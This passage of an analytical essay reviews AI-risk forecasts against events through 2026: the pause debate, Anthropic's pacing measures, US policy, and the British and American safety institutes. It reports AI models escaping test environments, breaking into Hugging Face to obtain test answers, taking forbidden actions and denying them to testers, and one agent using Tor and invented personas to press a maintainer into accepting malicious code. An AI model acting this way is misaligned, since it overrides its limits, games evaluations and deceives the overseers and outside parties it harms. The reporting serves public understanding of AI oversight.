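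David Manheim, another participant, accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, saying nobody was proposing a short pause in a few countries followed by no limits. He wanted national rules as a first step towards an international treaty. When a commenter offered to bet up to $1,000 that no one had effectively banned a powerful and profitable technology in the past 150 years, Manheim named CFCs and human cloning. Belrose replied that she opposed a global pause even if it could work, because a world authority strong enough to enforce one might become a permanent tyranny.

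### After the six months

No lab paused. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun" and listed what companies had done instead, including Amazon agreeing to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

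Governments were more active. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute pointed to congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained in the same document of "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Aguirre was hopeful that US legislation would pass in 2024. Congress passed no AI safety law that year.

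The critics who predicted a backlash were not much more accurate. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the institute had undermined its credibility with AI developers. Three years later, more than 1,200 of those developers' employees signed a statement about slowing AI down. The statement was far milder than the 2023 letter, but it is hard to reconcile with lasting damage to the idea. Yudkowsky's article does not seem to have greatly reduced MIRI's access to policymakers either, since the head of MIRI was a guest at a Senate forum within the year. Neither forecast of lost credibility came true, but the worry about crying wolf was partly borne out, because concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell until the end of 2024 before rising again among liberals.

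Yudkowsky was right that six months would not be enough, though few people had claimed it would be. His larger prediction, that everyone will die if development continues, has no date and is still unresolved.

Most of Belrose's forecasts were about what would follow a pause in at least one Western country. No country paused, so her predictions of illegal labs, a brain drain and conflict between countries remain untested. Her unconditional forecast that governments would not agree on a global pause held at least through December 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later agreed with her point about research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI to studying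 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause in 2023 would have cost Anthropic money, which is a reason to discount his view, but the slowdown he was arguing for in 2026 would also cost the company money.

Barnett's forecast of an indefinite ban had no deadline, so it is undecided too. He had noticed that campaigners' demands were moving toward such a ban, and that shift continued.

### From pausing to pacing

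In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 134,000 people signed. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement doesn't specify a length of time, and anyone who doubts that scientists will ever agree can reasonably call the ban indefinite.

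Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar demand into a bill in September 2026. As Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by December. In November Casar said that a narrower measure, banning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

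People inside the labs asked for much less. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, employees of rival labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but they did not ask any company to use them yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that every company did so at once, because a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. The AI Daily Brief's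 *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported the objection that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could, in theory, stop themselves.

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he added that this did not mean halting training. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of misaligned AI agents might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access without waiting for anyone else.

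On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff away from work on making models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

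StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader wondered whether this was safety-washing, the presentation of ordinary or empty measures as serious safety work, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The evaluators now working at Anthropic might be able to settle the question.

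OpenAI also paused training in the autumn and had not released its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the same LessWrong post, said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much as they had slowed Anthropic. Even together, these delays fall well short of what the institute requested in 2023, because they lasted weeks and did not include all the key developers.

### What a six-week delay buys

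The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them once the training run starts. Lifland thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

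He expected more from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Because each generation of AI now helps to build the next, a waiting period slows every round of improvement, not just one, as postponing a single training run does.

| Waiting period for each new model | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
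|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are uncertain, and they assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown lasting many years with China, so they have some reason to emphasise how little a voluntary delay achieves. Days of delay also measure only part of what Anthropic wanted. If its staff make the next model much harder to steal, that is useful even if the model arrives almost on schedule.

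### Did the prediction of neglect defeat itself?

Pessimists predicted that institutions would neglect AI risk, but in 2023 institutions gave it a good deal of attention. If they did so because pessimists had warned them, the prediction defeated itself, and its failure is weak evidence about what governments do when nobody warns them. Barnett instead thought the timing "strongly suggests" that impressive language models caused the response, with little help from effective altruists, a group that included many of the campaigners.

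Four kinds of evidence could help show whether the warnings mattered. If they did, officials should have acted soon after them, used the warnings' ideas or wording in official documents, and mentioned them when explaining what they did. Countries that had the same language models but heard fewer warnings should also have responded differently.

The timing supports Barnett, up to a point. Yudkowsky had warned about AI for some twenty years with little effect on governments, and then a great deal happened within a year of ChatGPT's release, so warnings alone were not enough. But the 2023 letter appeared eight days after GPT-4 and used that model as the limit for its proposed pause, so the timing can't separate the letter's effect from the model's. Pew's surveys can't separate them either, because concern jumped at some point in the roughly eight months between two surveys. Some of the responses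 the institute listed also began before both the letter and GPT-4. The European Commission, for example, proposed its AI law in 2021.

Official documents contain some evidence that the warnings had an effect. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and it also addressed large computing clusters and watermarks, which were on the institute's list. But the order contained no pause and did not cite the letter, and policy researchers had been discussing such measures for some time. The evidence is much clearer in Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech explaining why the risks needed attention, a week before he hosted the first AI safety summit.

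In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law also responded directly to the pause letter. They wrote that they agreed with its core message but not with its more alarmist claims, and they called for a global summit. Their response is good evidence that they had read the letter but weaker evidence that it changed their minds, since politicians often quote famous scientists to support things they already want to do. Tegmark linked the Senate hearings to the letter, and Russell joked that governments had at last returned to the office and read an email from approaching aliens, but their accounts need even more caution because both men had signed the letter.

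The most informative comparison is between China and Britain. China's early AI rules show that governments can regulate AI without warnings about extinction, but those rules did not focus on catastrophe. Britain, where the prime minister was quoting the extinction statement, organised a summit specifically about frontier AI. These are only two countries, and they differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the technology made governments want to act and the warnings influenced what they worried about.

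It is therefore unclear whether the warnings caused governments to act at all in 2023. The evidence partly supports the narrower claim that they shaped the content of the response, most clearly in Britain. This partly excuses pessimists for underestimating how much attention AI risk would get. It also somewhat weakens the case for Barnett's optimism, because thousands of scientists may not sign a letter warning of a future danger.

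### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some people argue the opposite, that warnings about AI made companies build it faster. For the 2023 letter, the evidence is little more than timing. When the institute published the letter, it already described labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", and ChatGPT's success had given large technology companies a commercial reason to join. Axios reported that some critics accused the signatories of hyping AI by exaggerating what current models could do. Hype can attract investors, but nobody has shown that this letter did, so the question remains open.

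The evidence is better for an older version of the charge, which concerns Anthropic. Amodei writes that his worries about AI's risks led to the company's founding. He hoped to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He also concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices but argues that they also copy its race to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

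Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's post shows how a person can be frightened of AI and still decide to build it. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the odds for everyone by up to 20 percentage points. But each company can believe it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone stop.

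So in at least one case, fear of AI helped to speed up its development, according to the man who runs the company. Nobody knows by how much, since Google, Meta and OpenAI would have been competing with each other anyway.

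## How Washington acted before and after the 2026 incidents

If warning shots produce action, the US government should have done more about AI risk after the incidents of summer 2026 than before them. The comparison starts in 2023, when President Biden placed binding duties on AI developers even though no AI system had yet broken out of a test and into another company's computers.

### Fifteen months of compulsory reports

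The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. It required the Commerce Department to start collecting reports within 90 days from any company building or planning to build a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

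Until Commerce wrote its own definition, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster right at that limit would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model that crossed the main threshold. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, so they would take longer. The government would therefore hear about most of the machines that could train such a model in a matter of weeks.

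The reporting rules did not require a licence or set a standard that a model had to meet before release. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance, the testing rule only required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had conducted none had nothing to hand over.

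The order impressed optimists. Barnett, whose essay appeared two days later, could point to a president acting on dangers that were still mostly hypothetical. The order mentioned deception, the subject of Barnett's forecast, but only in its definition of a dangerous model. The interim list of tests did not include deception, so the order fell short of the requirements he had predicted.

The order also depended on who was president, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, as one of Barnett's readers had feared. The revocation removed the federal government's basis for requiring developers to report their training runs, security measures and test results.

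The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Trump issued three orders with it to speed up data center construction, promote exports of American AI, and require agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's security measures as vigilance against foreign adversaries, with an emphasis on export controls, but officials used export controls against an American company less than a year later.

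### Two restrictions in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls for such a purpose.

The reasons for the order are still unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) wrote that the order reportedly came after Amazon flagged a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried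 about China using the model.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company was losing money while its models were off, so it had a motive to play down the problem. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Customers got the models back after several weeks.

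Two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Nolan wrote that officials "forced" the delay, which seems closer to the truth, since OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with the company, and that OpenAI planned its full release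 for 9 July.

Both restrictions came before the public knew of any of the summer's incidents, so they can't count as responses to them. Officials worried about what hackers or foreign governments might do with the models, rather than what the models might do on their own.

### The incidents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that two of its own models had carried out the attack (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). They had left an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test they were taking. One was an unreleased research system, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, part of the series that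 the White House had cleared two weeks earlier.

A day before that announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused that model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

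These events were mild compared with the disasters people had forecast. But they are a better test of the warning-shot theory than the chatbot misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares listed in 2025, because the AI systems broke into the computers of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any experiment.

### One senator's objection

The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* reported that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to meet Senator Mark Warner after the breach. By mid-September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

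On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if even one senator objects. The bill would have required any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy answered that another study could mean more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

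Warner's own AI safety bill also failed because of a Republican objection. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that two of Warner's other bills had passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and the other on customer service at the tax agency.

The lack of scheduled votes is more revealing than an objection, which shows only that one senator opposed a bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three main AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

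### Promises with dates attached

The White House preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page accord says that developers of frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and after release.
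2. An internal team confirms that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The first layer includes making sure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to the summer's disclosures, and it is good evidence that the incidents influenced the accord. But the accord might have happened without them, since the midterm elections were five weeks away and prominent people in the industry had spent September warning the public.

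The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices, and that OpenAI's existing controls had failed to contain the model in the Hugging Face breach.

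In October the administration became more demanding because of another incident, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Its new AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They gave themselves until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to warn the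 government of breaches and jailbreaks. Washington was thus starting to rebuild the flow of information from the labs, 21 months after Trump had ended compulsory reporting.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

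The table also includes the federal framework for testing new models, which the administration said it had completed on 3 August. Fortune (2026) reported that officials did not disclose its contents, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly reviewed a draft. In September a coalition asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

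| Date in 2026 | Measure | Binding or voluntary | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding | Order known, detailed reasons secret |
| Late June to 9 July | Staged release of GPT-5.6 | Voluntary on paper | Request known, criteria secret |
| 3 August | Federal testing framework | Voluntary | Secret |
| 16 September | Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Would have been law, but blocked | Public |
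| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary | Public |
| By 1 October | Warner's safety bill | Would have been law, but blocked | Public |
| October | Demand to report and fix rogue behaviour | A warning with no new rule behind it | Public |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | Voluntary | Public |

The suspension was the only measure with clear legal force, and the government disclosed little about its reasons for it. Everything Washington did publicly after the incidents relied on the companies' cooperation. The two bills would have created public rules that a court could enforce, but neither passed the Senate.

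### What forecasters had expected

The June restrictions came sooner than forecasters had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In Wave 9, it asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the order to Anthropic.

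Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. That is a fair reading of the question, though taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people is arguably more drastic than delaying its launch. GPT-5.6 is a closer fit because officials intervened before the release and cited security. The institute said it would watch whether the case met its criteria. The answer depends on whether a request that a company can hardly refuse is a restriction.

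If a request counts as a restriction, the event came about two weeks after the survey closed. If the experts' 25% is spread evenly over the roughly 31 months to the end of 2028, the chance of a restriction in any given half-month is 1 − 0.75^(0.5/31), or about 0.5%. The median expert seems to have underestimated how quickly a government hostile to regulation would step in once it saw a threat to national security, although nobody on the panel gave a two-week forecast and a single surprise can be bad luck. If a request does not count, the forecast remains unresolved.

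Panelists who expected an early restriction saw the EU's new powers, due in August 2026, as the earliest plausible trigger, but Washington acted in June, two months before that. Panelists who expected a late restriction argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. They were wrong about June, but their argument fits what the White House did from September on.

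### When the developer wants the limits

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Pessimists and optimists alike usually imagine a government deciding whether to restrain reckless companies, rather than a company asking the government to accept restraints.

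The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

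The government has a serious argument. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behavior, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the armed forces use their tools. But the designation also shows other developers that they can lose government business by insisting on safety limits. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal.

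### Attention, action and adequacy

One checkable prediction about attention is that by December 2026 the incidents would lead the White House and members of both parties in Congress to treat AI systems acting outside human control as a federal problem. This prediction was correct. Kennedy warned in the Senate about AI that improves itself beyond human control, the accord addressed unintended hacking, and the October directive responded to a specific incident. The link between events and what officials said is much clearer than it was in 2023.

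The prediction about action was that the incidents would lead the federal government to place new safety duties on frontier developers by the same date. It was partly borne out, because the government asked for new safety measures but gave none of them legal force. The verdict would be "borne out" if any official step is enough, and "not borne out" if only a law or regulation counts. The change of president in 2025 seems to have mattered more than anything the models did. Trump ended compulsory reporting by signing an order, and it was not restored after more than four months of alarming disclosures. That fits Yudkowsky's view that a shock does not make an institution competent, though it is one administration's response to fairly mild incidents, and a disaster that killed people might have changed Rand Paul's mind.

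Adequacy is harder to judge, so this section asks only whether, by December 2026, federal measures were in force that would make a repeat of the summer's incidents less likely. The prediction that they would be was wrong, because the accord's earliest deadline is December 31 and no agency is responsible for enforcing it. If the prediction had run to mid-2027, it would be undecided, because good auditors could help even without legal backing. The best evidence against a gloomier view is the June order, which showed that Washington can take a frontier model off the market in an evening, something it could not do with the 2023 reporting duties. To use that power well, officials must know which models are dangerous, but they cleared GPT-5.6 two weeks before OpenAI revealed its part in the breach.

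## Government AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Officials can consult them about which models are dangerous. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of the first AI safety summit.

Supporters hoped that the institutes would test powerful models before release, so that governments would no longer have to rely on developers' own safety claims. Officials described this hope vaguely. When the Commerce Department named the American institute's leaders, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called them "the best in their fields" and spoke of writing guidelines and working with allies. It is difficult to judge whether later events matched such general statements.

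Doubters worried that the institutes might not find good staff, because governments pay less than AI companies, that they might not have enough money for the work, and that companies might decline to share unreleased models. Britain's first technical results did little to settle the last point, because the five language models that AISI (2024) reported on in May 2024 were all already in public use.

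### How a test works

Safety institutes need access to a model to test it, but Britain's AISI has no legal power to make companies share one (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). CAISI, in the US, also relies on voluntary agreements, and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers also let AISI switch off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, so that testers can see its full capabilities.

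To measure hacking skill, AISI's staff build a cyber range, a realistic simulated network, and give an AI agent a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. The agent then works alone over many steps. Testers repeat the task because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 runs.

Models sometimes cheat on tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to do something forbidden or outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit it when testers questioned them afterwards.

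The institute then tells the developer what it found. The developer can fix the faults and list them in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The institute may also publish its own report.

Pre-release testing can go wrong at every stage. A company can refuse access, or grant it so late that testers have time only for the quickest checks. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Testers who find something alarming can't stop the release themselves, so they have to persuade the developer or someone in government to stop it.

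### Britain's institute and the American one

AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. AISI had almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
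| Funding in 2026 | A little under $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Testing | Seven models in one exercise in July 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Publishing | Still publishing in December 2026 | Stopped in June 2026 |

The figures on testing are not comparable. CAISI's total, which the Miami Herald took from an official announcement, could include several evaluations of the same model. The vulnerabilities that developers credit to each institute are a better basis for comparison. Transformer found several credited to AISI in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but none credited to CAISI. CAISI's public reports included two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026.

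CAISI seems to have talented staff. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But AISI has far more people, some of them senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top talent despite paying less than companies do. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, though their source for that is the annual report of the ministry that runs AISI.

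Some members of Congress want to give CAISI more money. A draft House bill would have authorised $100 million, but a spending ceiling limited the bill that a committee took up in late June to $20 million.

### New names

The British and US institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

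The institute's staff went on testing frontier models, although Lutnick's words had sounded like an end to its original work. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had been a more direct threat, since most of those staff were still on probation. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported in March that the institute had so far escaped, partly because Congress and the technology industry supported it. Its multi-agency taskforce on national security testing grew after the change of name, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By November 2026 CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

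The international network of institutes, formed in 2024, also survived by changing its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is a modest result for about two years' work, and developers don't have to follow it.

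### Testing becomes a secret

CAISI's serious setbacks came in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department deleted the details of CAISI's latest testing agreements from its website without explanation. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned other agencies to decide which models need special attention.

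The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to "trusted partners", which include firms running critical infrastructure.

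The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. CISA may not be much help, since it had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The process also measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that hacks no better than its rivals but is more likely to hack without permission.

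A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the instruction as a pause while the administration put the order into effect. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd, a Republican, argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about security holes in Chinese models.

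The pause was still in place five months later. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a tiny office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had also asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, although CAISI is supposed to be independent.

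The testing framework that the order called for is just as hard to examine, because the administration finished it in August but did not publish it. The White House did not disclose the measures it uses or when testing would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But officials then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

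Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train a model to pass tests they had seen, and hackers could copy a successful attack. But secrecy also means nobody outside the government can tell whether these tests would have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous before it helped break into Hugging Face.

### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

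AISI stopped the tests within an hour and reviewed all 122 runs. Across ten of them, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real harm.

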